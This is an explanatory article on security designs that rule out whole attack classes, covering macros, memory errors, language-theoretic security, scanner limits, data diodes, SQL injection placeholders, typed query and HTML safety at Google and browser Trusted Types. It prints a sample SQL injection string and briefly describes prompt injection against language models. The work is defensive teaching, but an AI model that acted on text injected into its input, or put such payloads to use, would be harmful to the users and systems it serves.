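# Security designs that remove whole classes of attack, from database queries to AI model files and agents

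## What it means to remove a class of attack

Most computer security work deals with flaws one at a time. Someone finds a flaw in a program, the maker fixes it, and users install the fix, ideally before an attacker exploits the flaw. Engineers can also design a file format, programming language or interface so that a whole class of attack is impossible, whatever an attacker sends. They have done this for databases, web pages and memory handling, and more recently for AI model files and AI agents that read text from strangers.

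A plain text file holds characters for a text editor to display. An office document, such as a spreadsheet, can also hold macros, which are small programs that automate work in the document. A macro can do much of what its user can do on the computer, including deleting files or downloading and starting another program. An attacker who e-mails a spreadsheet to a stranger therefore has some chance of taking over the stranger's machine. A text file gives the attacker no such chance, because the editor only displays the file's contents and never runs them.

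Suppose a company keeps receiving spreadsheets with malicious macros. It can fix the flaw that an attack relied on, such as a bug that let a macro start before the user agreed to it, but this does nothing about flaws that nobody has found yet. It can also scan incoming spreadsheets and block suspicious ones. Scanners catch a good deal, but an attacker can often obtain the same scanner and rewrite the macro until it gets through. Or the company can rule the attack out, by accepting only a format that cannot contain programs or by opening spreadsheets in a viewer that cannot run macros. Rewriting the macro then doesn't help the attacker. The drawback is that legitimate macros stop working too. Microsoft Office goes part of the way by blocking macros in files from the internet by default.

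*Software Security Knowledge Area* (Piessens, 2021), a chapter of a British reference work on cyber security, divides the field a little differently, by when a measure applies. Language and interface design prevents flaws, testing and code analysis detect them, and measures in the running program limit the harm from those that remain. "Detection" there means finding flaws in source code, which counts as part of fixing in the scheme above. Piessens adds that one technique can serve at all three points. For example, a language designer can build in a check that a program stays within the bounds of an array (a numbered row of memory cells), a tester can use the same check to expose bugs, and a developer can insert it into a finished program to block attacks. The check rules out a class of attack only if every array access, in every run, has to go through it.

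### Terms

- A vulnerability, in Piessens's definition, is the underlying cause of a security failure, meaning a case where the system misses its security objective. Example: a photo site promises to show pictures only to friends, but its programmers left out the friendship check for anyone who opens a picture's direct address.
- An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to cause the failure. Example: a script that collects private pictures through those addresses.
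- A class of attack consists of all attacks that depend on the same underlying condition. Example: every attack that works because a program reads its input as a command.
- A safety property is a statement that must hold in every run of a system, whatever input an attacker supplies. Example: "opening this file never starts a program". Hansen and Kern (2024), in *Tackling cybersecurity vulnerabilities through Secure by Design*, use the name "security invariants" for such properties at Google.
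- A risky operation is safe only if some condition holds at the moment it runs. Example: releasing a block of memory, which is safe only if no other part of the program will use that block again.
- A safe abstraction is a module that contains risky operations but has an interface no caller can use unsafely. Example: a database library that offers no way to put a user's text into the command part of a query.
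- The trusted base is the part of a system that must be correct for the safety property to hold. Example: for the plain text file, the editor and the operating system under it.

### Data, code and the reader

Whether a file is data or code depends on what the program reading it does with the bytes, though people tend to sort files into the two kinds and regard the data as harmless. A text editor displays the scripts in a web page as text, while a browser runs the same bytes.

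Problems often start when text passes from one program to another. Piessens describes attacks that happen in several phases. A visitor leaves a comment containing a script on a website, and the database stores it without harm. Later the site inserts the comment into a page, and another visitor's browser runs the script. The programmer who wrote the page may not have known whether anyone had cleaned the comment before storing it.

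The boundary between data and code can also fail inside a single program. In many systems, a program's compiled code and its record of which instruction comes next share an address space with its data, so a program that writes past the end of an array may overwrite either one. A text editor with that bug could run code from a plain text file.

A format is safe only relative to the programs that read it, so anyone who calls it safe needs to name those programs. Plain text does nothing when opened in a correct editor, but a command shell runs the same text as commands. A language model is an awkward case because it receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document can change what the model does. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection.

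### Why agencies and large developers speak of classes

Most software has no precise list of everything it must never do, as Piessens observes, although a developer could in principle write one and check the software against it. Software security in practice is therefore often about avoiding known classes of bugs that let an attacker disrupt almost any program, whatever its purpose.

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made this into a public campaign called Secure by Design, which urged software makers to take over more of the security burden from their customers. *Categorically Unsafe Software*, by Lord, Cable and Zabierek, explains the agency's reasoning by comparing software to aviation. Air safety experts look beyond an incident's immediate cause and recommend changes to the training, maintenance and cockpit design that contributed to it. A software maker can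 do something similar by grouping its defects by kind. It can then see which kinds recur and whether they are becoming rarer, and look for one remedy that prevents every defect of a given kind. The three also expect that customers would have fewer urgent updates to install, developers would be interrupted less often, and attackers would lose their easiest methods.

Their main evidence is a comparison of two lists from MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the standard catalogues of software flaws. In 2007 MITRE named 13 "unforgivable" vulnerabilities. Most of them were still present, in one form or another, in its 2023 analysis of "stubborn" weaknesses, although developers had known for years or decades how to prevent most of these classes at scale. This is good evidence that the classes persist across the industry, but weaker evidence about any one company, since a class can stay on the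 list long after some firms have eliminated it. Lord and colleagues say some firms appear to have done so with SQL injection, in which a database reads part of a user's input as a command.

The counts also depend on the quality of public vulnerability records. Each record has a field for the type of coding error, but Lord and colleagues complain that many of the organisations that create the records do not fill it in diligently. The problem remained in September 2026, when CISA published a plan to improve the data. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reports that outside experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released baseline figures for measuring improvement.

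There is also evidence that the worst flaws have few causes. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, a paper by Google security engineers, reviews a 2023 ranking of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. Memory errors rank 1st, 4th, 7th and 12th. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script ends up in a page that someone else opens, is second, and SQL injection is third. The top four weaknesses therefore all arise because programs either access memory they should not or read data as code. The paper also cites reports from Microsoft and from Google's Chrome and Android teams, among others, that memory errors cause a substantial majority of severe vulnerabilities in large C and C++ codebases. The same share should not be expected in software written in other languages, many of which prevent most such errors.

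These flaws survive even though every competent programmer knows about them, and Google's engineers attribute this to the number of chances to make a mistake. For example, a developer might try to reduce a large C++ program's memory use by adding a statement that releases some objects once the program seems to have finished with them. If code in a distant part of the program, which the developer may never have seen, still uses one of those objects, the program now has a memory vulnerability, though each piece looks reasonable on its own. A big program may contain hundreds or thousands of such risky operations. Training does not prevent every mistake, and in the engineers' experience code review, testing and scanning find only a fraction of them. They concluded that responsibility for preventing these flaws has to move from developers to their tools and languages. Many of Google's user-facing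 applications now run on frameworks that do this, with close to no remaining flaws of the relevant kinds. This is Google's account of its own systems, and few software makers have as much control over the tools their developers use.

### Secure by Design in 2026

CISA never had the power to require any of this. Its *Secure by Design Pledge* was voluntary and not legally binding, and it asked manufacturers to make a good-faith effort over one year towards a set of goals. A company that made no measurable progress was only encouraged to tell the agency what it had tried. Hundreds of companies signed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

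The people behind the campaign have since left CISA. Jack Cable left in January 2025, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their departures that April, according to MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Lord and Zabierek had taken the Trump administration's deferred-resignation offer, and said the programme's future was in doubt. The programme did not end immediately, since CISA still had a manager for it in June 2025.

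In October 2026 CISA published a ten-page strategy for the years to 2030. Starks (2026), in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*, reports that guidance on software security is one of four objectives under the first of the strategy's three pillars. The article also reports critics' view that budget cuts have left CISA badly understaffed. Coker (2026), in *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy*, cites the acting director, Nick Andersen, as saying that even a strong defence may not keep intruders out, so the agency must detect them quickly and evict them. CISA has kept software security among its goals, but its leadership now talks mostly about detection and recovery.

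Much of the other activity in 2026 went into fixing flaws, because AI systems had begun to find them in great numbers. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others to find and repair vulnerabilities in critical open-source software. In July the White House launched a clearinghouse for sharing and patching AI-discovered flaws. *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026) describes it as an attempt to centralise the work. By September CISA was ending its weekly vulnerability roundups. *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026) connects the change to an "AI-fueled avalanche of bug reports" that companies needed help to sort.

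Lord and Zabierek, who launched a non-profit called the Software Safety Institute on 9 November 2026, draw the opposite lesson from that avalanche. Their launch post, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026), argues that the defects AI now finds have sat in shipping code for years and belong to the same classes that topped the lists two decades ago. It also argues that faster patching cannot keep pace. The post, which asks for donations, gives no figures for either claim. The claim about classes fits the MITRE comparison. The claim about pace is a forecast, and AI may speed up repair as well as discovery. Even so, making a flaw impossible to write avoids relying on customers to install a repair.

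### What removing a class leaves in place

Removing one class of attack does not remove the others. A program in a memory-safe language can still allow injection by building a database query out of a stranger's text. The photo site from the list of terms could rule out memory errors and injection and still show private pictures to anyone with the address, because the flaw is in a rule specific to that site. A plain text file, which cannot carry a macro, can still contain a false bank account number that a person may pay money into. In Washington Technology's *Secure by Design is just the start, CISA official says* (2025), Kirk Lawrence, CISA's programme manager, compared secure design to locking the front door, a first step that may not keep a burglar out.

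A designer also cannot remove every class of attack by working through a complete list. Piessens reports that no existing classification of vulnerabilities is complete, and doubts that a useful complete one could exist. A designer can show at most that a named class is absent for named readers, as long as the trusted base is correct.

An AI system takes in material from strangers at several stages, and a different component reads it at each. Developers gather training data, much of it from public websites where anyone can post, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to fit that data. Other people then download the finished model as a file, often from someone they have never met, and a program called a loader turns the file into a working model in memory. Once running, the model itself reads web pages, e-mails and documents.

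## Choosing what to rule out and where to enforce it

A website might let anyone upload an AI model, which it then runs on its servers so that visitors can try it. An uploaded file could make a server run an attacker's program, which might steal passwords or other customers' models. Before the site's owners pick a file format or write any code, they need to decide exactly what should be impossible, which they can do in four steps.

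1. Name the attack. A stranger uploads a file, the site's loader opens it, and the server runs a program that the stranger chose.
2. Find the condition that every instance needs. Some model formats let a file list functions for the loader to call, and the attack works only if the loader calls them.
3. Turn the negation of that condition into a safety property: "loading a file never calls a function that the file chose".
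4. Check that a machine can decide the property. Predicting what the loader will do with an arbitrary file is hard, so the owners narrow the property to something a program can check. The file must contain only descriptions of arrays and the numbers in them, and the loader must have no code for handling anything else.

It is easy to misidentify the condition. Memory errors in the loader, like those in the text editor described earlier, need a separate security property. Owners who wrote down only "no file can take over the server" might believe that a new file format had dealt with these errors too.

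The narrowing in the last step is common in practice. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), an account of Google's methods, gives the example of a database query that is safe to run only if someone has "safely constructed" it. That condition is too vague for a compiler to check, so Google instead requires every piece of the query's text to come from the program's own source code, which a compiler can check. The stricter rule also forbids some harmless queries, which Google accepts.

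The owners of the model site might consider three properties for an uploaded file:

- "Contains nothing malicious" is what they really want, but it is hard even to define. A program that deletes files is malicious if it arrives disguised as a language model and useful if someone wanted to free up disk space.
- "Passes a scanner" takes a machine a few seconds to decide, but a file can pass with a working attack inside it.
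- "Describes only arrays of numbers" leaves out a lot. The numbers could belong to a bad model, or to one with a backdoor. But a machine can decide it, and a file that meets it has no way to list a function for the loader to call. Safetensors, a model format covered later, is built around a property like this.

### Why no program can detect every virus

If files may contain arbitrary programs, no scanner can separate the malicious ones from the rest without error. Cohen (1987) proved this for viruses in *Computer Viruses*, where a virus is any program that infects others, meaning that it changes them so that they carry a copy of it, not necessarily an exact one.

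No detector can examine any program and always decide correctly whether it is a virus. Suppose one could. An attacker could then write a program that contains the detector and runs it on the program itself. If the detector's answer is "virus", the program does nothing, so it isn't a virus and the detector is wrong. If the answer is "not a virus", the program infects other files, so the detector is wrong again.

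A detector can avoid this contradiction by making mistakes in only one direction. For example, a detector that labels every program a virus never misses one. It would be useless as antivirus software, but the model site does something similar when it accepts only arrays of numbers. The site rejects all programs, so it never has to tell harmless ones from harmful ones.

Cohen also notes that a defender can build a detector for any given virus, but an attacker can write a virus that evades any given detector. The paper's sample virus writes 1234567 on the first line of each file it infects, so a defender can refuse to run files that start with that line. The attacker can then switch to 123456.

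The same difficulty applies beyond viruses. Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues (2017) point to Rice's theorem in *Curing the Vulnerable Parser*. Under this theorem, no general method can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. Their example is the DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain and accepted programs as contracts. The program that emptied the fund was a valid Ethereum program, so it passed the input check.

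A checker can confirm that a file describes only arrays without making such a prediction. If the file begins with a list giving each array's number type, its dimensions and the range of bytes that holds its numbers, the checker can go through the list one array at a time. It confirms that the type is on a short list of permitted ones, then works out the array's size. An array of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte numbers, for example, must take up 33,554,432 bytes. The checker then confirms that the stated range has that length, lies inside the file and doesn't overlap another array's range. The list is finite and each entry takes a limited number of steps, so the checker always finishes with a yes or a no. An attacker who knows all the rules can still put a program's bytes in an array, but the software that loads the file will treat them only as numbers.

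### What retries do to a good scanner

An imperfect scanner may still be worth having. Evans (2017) argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice. Suppose the model site buys a scanner that catches 99% of malicious files.

An attacker who uploads one file has a 1% chance of success. But most sites let people try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the scanner catches all of 100 files is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

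1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If a scanner catches 99% of malicious files and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one file past it in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 459. A scanner that catches 99.9% raises the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance to about 1,000, which is not many for someone who generates the files automatically.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. Uploading the same file 100 times will usually produce the same result each time, and the site can ban an account after a few rejections. But an attacker who has a copy of the scanner, like the macro writer earlier, can test files privately until one passes. Their first upload to the site will then almost always succeed, even though the scanner caught 99% of the files in its maker's tests.

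Scanning is still useful as a second layer, though a catch rate is not a guarantee of safety. *Two decades of secure software development*, Poll's review of the field, argues that some flaws will always get past prevention and some threats will be overlooked, so organisations need ways to detect and respond to incidents.

### Accepting the simplest language that does the job

The most developed theory of how to choose a checkable property is language-theoretic security (LangSec), which treats the inputs a program should accept as a language with a grammar. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued that an exploit is a kind of program, written as an input, that runs on the bugs and features of the target's input-handling code. The more kinds of computation that code can perform, the more an attacker can make it do.

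Computer scientists rank languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them:

- A regular language needs only a machine with a fixed number of states. Example: dates written as four digits, two digits and two digits.
- A context-free language can have parts nested inside similar parts to any depth, so the machine also needs a stack to keep track of them. Example: correctly matched brackets.
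- In a context-sensitive language, whether one part is valid can depend on another part some distance away. Example: a message that states its own length.
- At the top are languages that no machine can be guaranteed to recognise in finite time.

Sassaman and colleagues also say that inputs that can express any computation can't be checked. This applies to what the input does, since a machine can easily check that a file is grammatical Python but can't decide in general what the program will do.

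LangSec's practical advice is to accept the least powerful language that does the job, and to recognise the whole input before acting on any of it. Bratus and colleagues describe the problems that arise when a program scatters its checks and starts using data before it has finished checking it. The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was one such problem. Each message had an outer length and an inner length, and OpenSSL never compared the two. An attacker could send a four-byte message with an inner length of 65,535, and the server would reply with that many bytes from its own memory.

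The array format has the same weakness, because the dimensions, byte ranges and file size all have to agree. A programmer could forget one of the comparisons, or multiply dimensions so large that the result wraps round to a small number. So the property has to be decidable, and the checker has to be simple enough for people to get right.

Another danger is that two programs may read the same file differently. Sassaman and colleagues describe this problem in the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. One certificate listed an attacker's site, two banks and a wildcard. OpenSSL read only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for any site. The model site would have the same problem if it checked uploads with one parser and loaded them with another.

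Poll therefore recommends parsing an input once into a suitable data structure, because a separate validation step adds another parser with bugs of its own. Hammer, a toolkit by several of the LangSec researchers, works this way. The programmer writes the grammar as ordinary code, which both checks the input and builds the objects the rest of the program uses.

The evidence for LangSec is encouraging but fairly thin. LangSec's *The Tower of Babel*, the project's website, reports that its parser for DNP3, a complicated protocol for industrial control systems, withstood advanced fuzzing (bombardment with malformed inputs) where other implementations did not. Bratus and colleagues counted 850 public vulnerabilities related to XML, a document format that can direct its parser to fetch other files, and 96 related to the simpler JSON. They suggest that XML's fetching feature, which accounted for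 216 of the 850, may explain the gap, but the counts don't adjust for how much software uses each format. They also describe how the ASN.1 standard was supposed to remove ambiguity by specifying message formats formally, but had encoding rules and tools complicated enough to cause a series of well-known bugs.

Sassaman and colleagues go further, saying that a system cannot in practice be made secure unless its inputs are simple to parse. Their examples show only that complex formats produce many flaws.

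### Older versions of the same advice

Much of this has a long history. Poll credits Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder with setting out general principles for secure design in the 1970s. Several of their principles, published in 1975, apply directly to the model site:

- Base access on permission, and refuse everything else by default. If the owners leave a harmless number type off the permitted list, a user will soon complain. If they leave an attack off a forbidden list, they may never notice.
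- Check every access. The site has to check files that arrive through its programming interface or from an old backup, as well as those from the upload page.
- Don't rely on a secret design. A scanner loses value when attackers learn its rules, while the site can publish its grammar.
- Keep the mechanism small. Normal use rarely reveals an unwanted way in, so someone has to read the code line by line.
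- Give each program the least privilege it needs. Sassaman and colleagues extend this one by counting computing power as a privilege.

Daniel Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, called least privilege a distraction. Sassaman and colleagues reply that the principle needs updating, and that Bernstein's own advice to avoid parsing wherever possible fits their version of it.

*The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) makes a similar recommendation for the web, which is to publish information in the least powerful suitable language. The main aim was to let other people reuse the information, and better security was a side benefit. A search engine can read a table of temperatures, but if a small program displays the same temperatures, the search engine may not even be able to identify them as weather data. The paper also warns that people resort to clumsy workarounds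 when a language is too weak. If the model site's format left out something that users needed, they might start sending a script alongside the file, which would make the original attack possible again.

### Where to enforce the property

The owners can enforce a property at several places, and each protects against something slightly different.

| Place | What it can guarantee | Main cost | What users lose |
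|---|---|---|---|
| File format | The file has no way to request that a program run | Converting old files and writing a correct loader | Anything the format can't express, such as custom code |
| Programming interface | The site's developers can load files only through a safe function | Expert design and review, and changes to old code | Direct access to the risky operation |
| Programming language | The loader can't corrupt memory | Rewriting code, and some checks while it runs | Some low-level control and sometimes speed |
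| Hardware | The processor blocks an operation even if the software is faulty | New chips, which are slow to replace | Software that needs the blocked operation |
| Network layout | Data can't cross a given link in a given direction | Extra equipment and special software | Two-way communication over that link |

A restriction in the file format protects everyone who opens the file with a correct loader, whereas an interface protects only the programs that use it. Kern describes how Google makes sure that its programs use the safe interfaces. An automatic check rejects code that performs a risky operation directly, and the error message points to the safe alternative. A module that needs the operation must go on a list controlled by experts, who can review the whole module. A small team maintains these tools for thousands of developers. The system protects against honest mistakes but was never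 meant to stop a malicious programmer, who in Java, for example, could use a feature called reflection to change the private parts of a module.

A language can apply its rules to all ordinary code. In Rust, the compiler rejects risky memory operations outside specially marked blocks. Some checks can only happen while the program runs, and the program may stop if one fails. Kern notes that a crash can let an attacker take a service offline. A crash is usually much better than letting the attacker control the service, but it could be unacceptable in a medical device.

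Hardware can restrict programs further. Sassaman and colleagues proposed reconfigurable chips that would give each parser only the kind of machine its input language requires, so a parser for a regular language would run on hardware with a fixed number of states. Ordinary processors enforce much cruder rules, such as blocking code from running in memory marked as data. Enforcement in hardware covers many programs at once, but a processor has no information about a program's purpose and can't distinguish a valid model file from an invalid one.

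### One-way network links

A data diode is a network link that can carry data in only one direction. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A power station might use one to send turbine readings to an office. Even an attacker who controls every computer in the office can't send a command back through the fibre, because the office end has no transmitter. The trusted base for this property is small, consisting mainly of the hardware at the two ends and whoever installed it.

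The one-way link causes considerable inconvenience. Most network software expects replies, so the operators need special software at each end to simulate them. The sender can't tell whether a message arrived, so it may have to send everything twice or add error-correction data. An engineer at home can see that a turbine is overheating but can't use the link to slow it down.

A diode also doesn't stop attacks that travel in the permitted direction. A military network might use one to import files without letting secrets leak out through the same link, but a virus can come in with the files. Cohen demonstrated the same weakness in 1984 on a Univac computer whose software let information move only towards higher levels of secrecy. A programmer new to that type of machine, helped by one who hadn't used it for five years, needed 26 hours of computer time to write and demonstrate a virus that spread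 from one level to a higher one. The virus exploited no bug, since the rules allowed information to move that way.

A second rule, which stops trusted users and programs from reading less trusted data, would have blocked the virus. But if a system applies both rules to the same levels, nothing can move between them. Cohen concluded that complete isolation was the only policy then known to be provably safe, and that most people would find it unacceptable because they want to benefit from each other's work.

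The model site couldn't put its servers behind an inward diode, because visitors would never receive the models' answers. Even at the power station, the diode blocks only attacks that come through its own cable. Someone can still carry an infected USB stick into the control room, or plug in a second cable because the first is inconvenient.

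## Keeping data from being read as commands in databases and web pages

The photo site from earlier might keep its pictures in a database and let visitors search the public ones by album. For each search, the site's program sends the database a command in SQL, the language most databases use. The easiest way to write the command is to join the visitor's text to the rest of it:

```
"SELECT file FROM photos WHERE public = 1 AND album = '" + album + "'"
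```

A visitor who types `Beach` gets the public photos in the Beach album. But a visitor can also type `x' OR 'a' = 'a`, and the database then receives this:

```
SELECT file FROM photos WHERE public = 1 AND album = 'x' OR 'a' = 'a'
```

The quotation mark after the x ends the album name, so the database reads the rest of the visitor's text as part of the command. SQL evaluates AND before OR, and 'a' always equals 'a', so the condition is true for every photo in the database and the visitor gets all the private pictures. The same mistake can let an attacker change data. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes a password-reset form where an attacker adds SQL to the reset code and sets the administrator's password.

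The safe version has a placeholder where the visitor's text would go:

```
"SELECT file FROM photos WHERE public = 1 AND album = ?"
```

The program sends the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command with the question mark still in it, which fixes what the command does. It will find photos that are public and whose album name equals a value supplied later. The database has finished parsing when the value arrives, so it treats a quotation mark in the value as an ordinary character. The hostile text now produces a search for an album called `x' OR 'a' = 'a`, which presumably doesn't exist.

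Some database drivers (the software between a program and its database) escape the value, which means marking its special characters as ordinary text, and then put it into the command. The escaping code is then part of the trusted base.

Placeholders have been standard advice for years, but programmers have to remember to use them. SEI's *IDS00-J. Prevent SQL injection*, a Java coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University, says that they prevent injection "when used correctly". A programmer can still insert a visitor's text directly into a command that has placeholders elsewhere. In MyBatis, a Java library, the safe form, `#{}`, differs by only one character from the unsafe `${}`, as Google's documentation for a rival library points out. Some programmers may have learned to write unsafe queries in class. *');DROP TABLE textbooks;--* (Taylor and Sakharkar, 2019) found that two of seven database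 textbooks presented injectable queries as examples of correct code.

### Making the unsafe query fail to compile

A reviewer can't always tell whether a query is safe by looking at the line that runs it. Kern gives the example of a function that takes a search condition as an argument, joins it to a query and runs the result. The function is safe if its callers pass only conditions written by the program's developers. If one of them passes text from a web form, the program is open to injection. Each caller may have received the condition from another function, so the reviewer could end up reading most of the program.

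The program can't check this when it runs the query, because a string is a sequence of characters with no record of where they came from. Google solves this by recording the origin in the type, the label a compiler uses to identify what kind of value it has. Its programmers write queries as values of a type called TrustedSqlString, which always satisfy the rule from the last section that each piece of the query's text comes from the program's own source code.

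The rule holds because of how programmers can create these values. The type's constructors accept only constants, meaning text that a programmer typed into the source code. In the Go language, Google's book shows how to do this with a private type. Go converts a constant to the private type automatically, but it won't convert a variable unless the programmer names the type, and code outside the module can't name it. The compiler therefore treats these two lines differently:

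```
NewQuery("SELECT file FROM photos WHERE album = ?")            // compiles
NewQuery("SELECT file FROM photos WHERE album = '" + album + "'")  // error
```

In Java, an extra compiler check does the same job. A programmer can also append one constant to another or join two TrustedSqlStrings. The result is always safe because a query starts as a constant and each step adds only text from the source code.

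The last part of the design is a database interface that Kern calls SafeDB. It keeps the ordinary database connection in a private field and offers a query function that accepts a TrustedSqlString and any values for its placeholders. Visitors' text can reach the database only as one of those values.

### From a precondition to a type

Kern derives this design from a standard method for proving programs correct. In that method, {P} S {Q} means that if condition P holds before statement S runs, condition Q holds afterwards. For a database query, S is the call that runs it, P is "all the query's text comes from the source code", and Q is "no outsider's text has run as a command".

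Suppose a function f receives a value x, carries out some steps s₁ to sₙ, and then performs a risky operation that is safe only if condition R holds. If f may assume P(x), the proof that it is safe is

{P(x)} s₁; …; sₙ {R(x)}.

Someone can check this proof by reading f alone, but everyone who calls f now has to prove P(x). If 500 places in the program call f, they need 500 more proofs, plus others wherever a caller got x from elsewhere. Software can check such proofs, but it would have to process the whole program, and the whole development team would have to learn to use it.

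Kern avoids this by attaching P to a type. Let W be a type that stores x in a private field, and suppose that

- the constructors of W create a value only when P(x) holds,
- every function in W's module keeps P(x) true, and
- code outside the module can't change x.

Then P holds for every value of type W that the program creates. If f accepts a W instead of a plain x, the proof of f can assume P. Its callers don't have to prove anything; they only have to pass a W, which an ordinary compiler already checks.

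Some conditions don't need a special type because f can test them as it runs, such as whether a position is within an array's length. A string's origin does need one, because no test on the characters can recover it.

Together, the local proofs show that nowhere in the program can text from a visitor reach the database as part of a command. The build rejects any call that sends a command to the database from outside SafeDB. SafeDB accepts only a TrustedSqlString, and that type's constructors use only text from the source code.

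This argument holds for a program of any size, and it still holds when the ordinary code changes. Experts must read every module that contains risky operations and check that none of these modules tampers with another's private data. Kern notes that the experts' reasoning is usually careful but informal. He considers this acceptable because the modules are small, and because most injection flaws have come from application code that used a risky operation directly rather than from mistakes in well-reviewed libraries.

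### What the compiler can't rule out

A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a column. If visitors to the photo site can sort pictures by date or by title, the programmer can write two constants, `ORDER BY date` and `ORDER BY title`, and use the visitor's choice to select which one goes into the query. This is safe, and the code compiles.

A programmer can take the same technique too far. Kern describes a function that stores every character as a separate constant, then builds a TrustedSqlString by looking up the constant for each character in a visitor's text. All the text technically comes from the source code, but the visitor has chosen every character. The compiler cannot distinguish this function from the one that sorts photos, because both use a visitor's input to choose between constants. Kern reports that this has not been a significant problem at Google, because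 such code is so obviously wrong that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it.

Some languages also let code bypass private fields and types, as Java's reflection does, though Go doesn't let reflection change private fields. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, deliberately lets a value's real type differ from its declared one. In *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, Wang, Bangert and Kern show how a programmer could use this to disguise a browser object as a harmless one, so that Google's checker misses a dangerous operation on it. They rely on code review to catch such tricks, which look out of place in normal code.

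Because the method assumes well-meaning programmers, Kern says it is not intended for places such as a cloud service that runs its customers' programs.

### Build checks and reviewed exceptions

The proof above also depends on the build check described earlier, which is deliberately crude and doesn't trace where text came from. Google's book acknowledges that developers sometimes have to change code that was already safe. In the company's experience, developers accept this if the error appears while they are still writing the code and is easy to fix. More elaborate checkers raise fewer false alarms, but they take longer to run and their findings can be hard for developers to understand.

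Kern suggests that a small project may not need special tools and can instead run a text search for the names of risky functions before accepting each change.

Some programs can't follow the rule, such as a data-analysis tool that lets people run their own SQL queries on their own data. For these cases, Google has a separate package called `unsafequery`, which turns any string into a query. A security engineer has to approve each new use. According to Google's book, one engineer at a time handles these and similar requests part-time, for hundreds to thousands of active developers. If several teams ask for the same exception, the library's maintainers can add a safe way to do what they need.

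Wang and colleagues found from review records that the equivalent system for web code produced fewer than eight review requests a week between October 2018 and February 2019. Google's developers were submitting about 10,000 changes to JavaScript files a week, so reviewers had to look at fewer than one change in a thousand.

Old code takes more work to convert than new code. When Google introduces a new rule, it first exempts all existing violations so that programs still compile, then blocks new ones and gradually rewrites the rest. One product team with a few tens of web developers took about a year to clean up most of its code. Until a team finishes, the proof doesn't cover its whole program, since any exempt file might still contain an unsafe query.

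### Why web pages are harder

Cross-site scripting has the same cause as SQL injection, but HTML, the language of web pages, has nothing like a placeholder. A site that shows a stranger's comment has to send the page as a single piece of text that already includes the comment.

The site can escape the stranger's text, for example by replacing each `<` with the code `&lt;`, which browsers display as a `<` without treating it as the start of a tag. This works in the body of a comment but not everywhere else:

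| Where the text goes | What an attacker can do | Safe treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Between tags, as in a comment | Add a tag that starts a script | Escape the special characters |
| The address of a link | Use an address beginning `javascript:`, which runs code when someone clicks it | Allow only harmless kinds of address |
| The address of a script to load | Give the address of the attacker's own script | Refuse outside text, and accept only addresses that the site's programmers trust |

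A `javascript:` address doesn't always contain special characters, so escaping can leave it unchanged. Google therefore uses a different type for each situation: SafeHtml for content between tags, SafeUrl for links, and TrustedResourceUrl for script addresses.

Programmers usually write pages as templates, which are ordinary HTML with gaps for the parts that vary. Google's template system parses the HTML around each gap to work out where the text will go. It then either escapes the text for that position or accepts only a value of the right type. Wang and colleagues require such a system to be strict, meaning that programmers can't switch off the escaping for a particular gap. Many systems are more lenient, including Django, a popular web framework for Python, which escapes text automatically but lets programmers exempt a string by marking it as safe.

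Positions can also be nested. A page might have a button whose HTML includes a line of JavaScript, which includes a user's name in quotation marks. If the template system escapes a quotation mark in the name for HTML only, the browser will turn it back into a quotation mark before running the JavaScript, and the name can break out of its quotes. The system has to escape the name for JavaScript first and then for HTML. Google's book advises starting with a small library that handles common cases well and leaving unusual ones to expert review.

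### Trusted Types in the browser

Templates on a server can't prevent every scripting attack, because JavaScript in the visitor's browser builds much of a modern page. Wang and colleagues give the example of a search page whose script copies the search term from the page's address into the page. An attacker can put HTML containing a script in a link to that page and persuade someone to click it. This is called DOM-based cross-site scripting, after the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal representation of a page.

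More than 60 browser functions and properties can turn text into running code in this way, according to *Trusted Types* (2024), a draft standard from W3C, the main standards body for the web. A JavaScript program can also choose which property to change while it is running, so a compiler may be unable to tell whether a given line uses one of these functions or properties.

Trusted Types, which grew out of Google's work, moves the check into the browser. A site turns it on by sending an instruction with each page. The browser then blocks any attempt to pass an ordinary string to one of the dangerous functions and raises an error. These functions accept only special objects, such as TrustedHTML, which a script can create only through a policy. A policy is a set of functions that the site's developers write to clean up or reject strings. The site can also list allowed policies by name, so that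 other code can't add its own.

The policies play the same role as the constructors of TrustedSqlString, and they are the code that experts need to review. However, the browser doesn't check whether a policy is safe, and it would accept the results of one that returned every string unchanged. W3C explains that "trusted" means only that the developer is confident in a value, which may still be dangerous.

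This is a particular risk with the default policy, an optional feature meant for old code. The browser sends any ordinary string through it automatically, which lets a site turn on Trusted Types before it has rewritten all its scripts. If the default policy returns every string unchanged, Trusted Types gives no protection.

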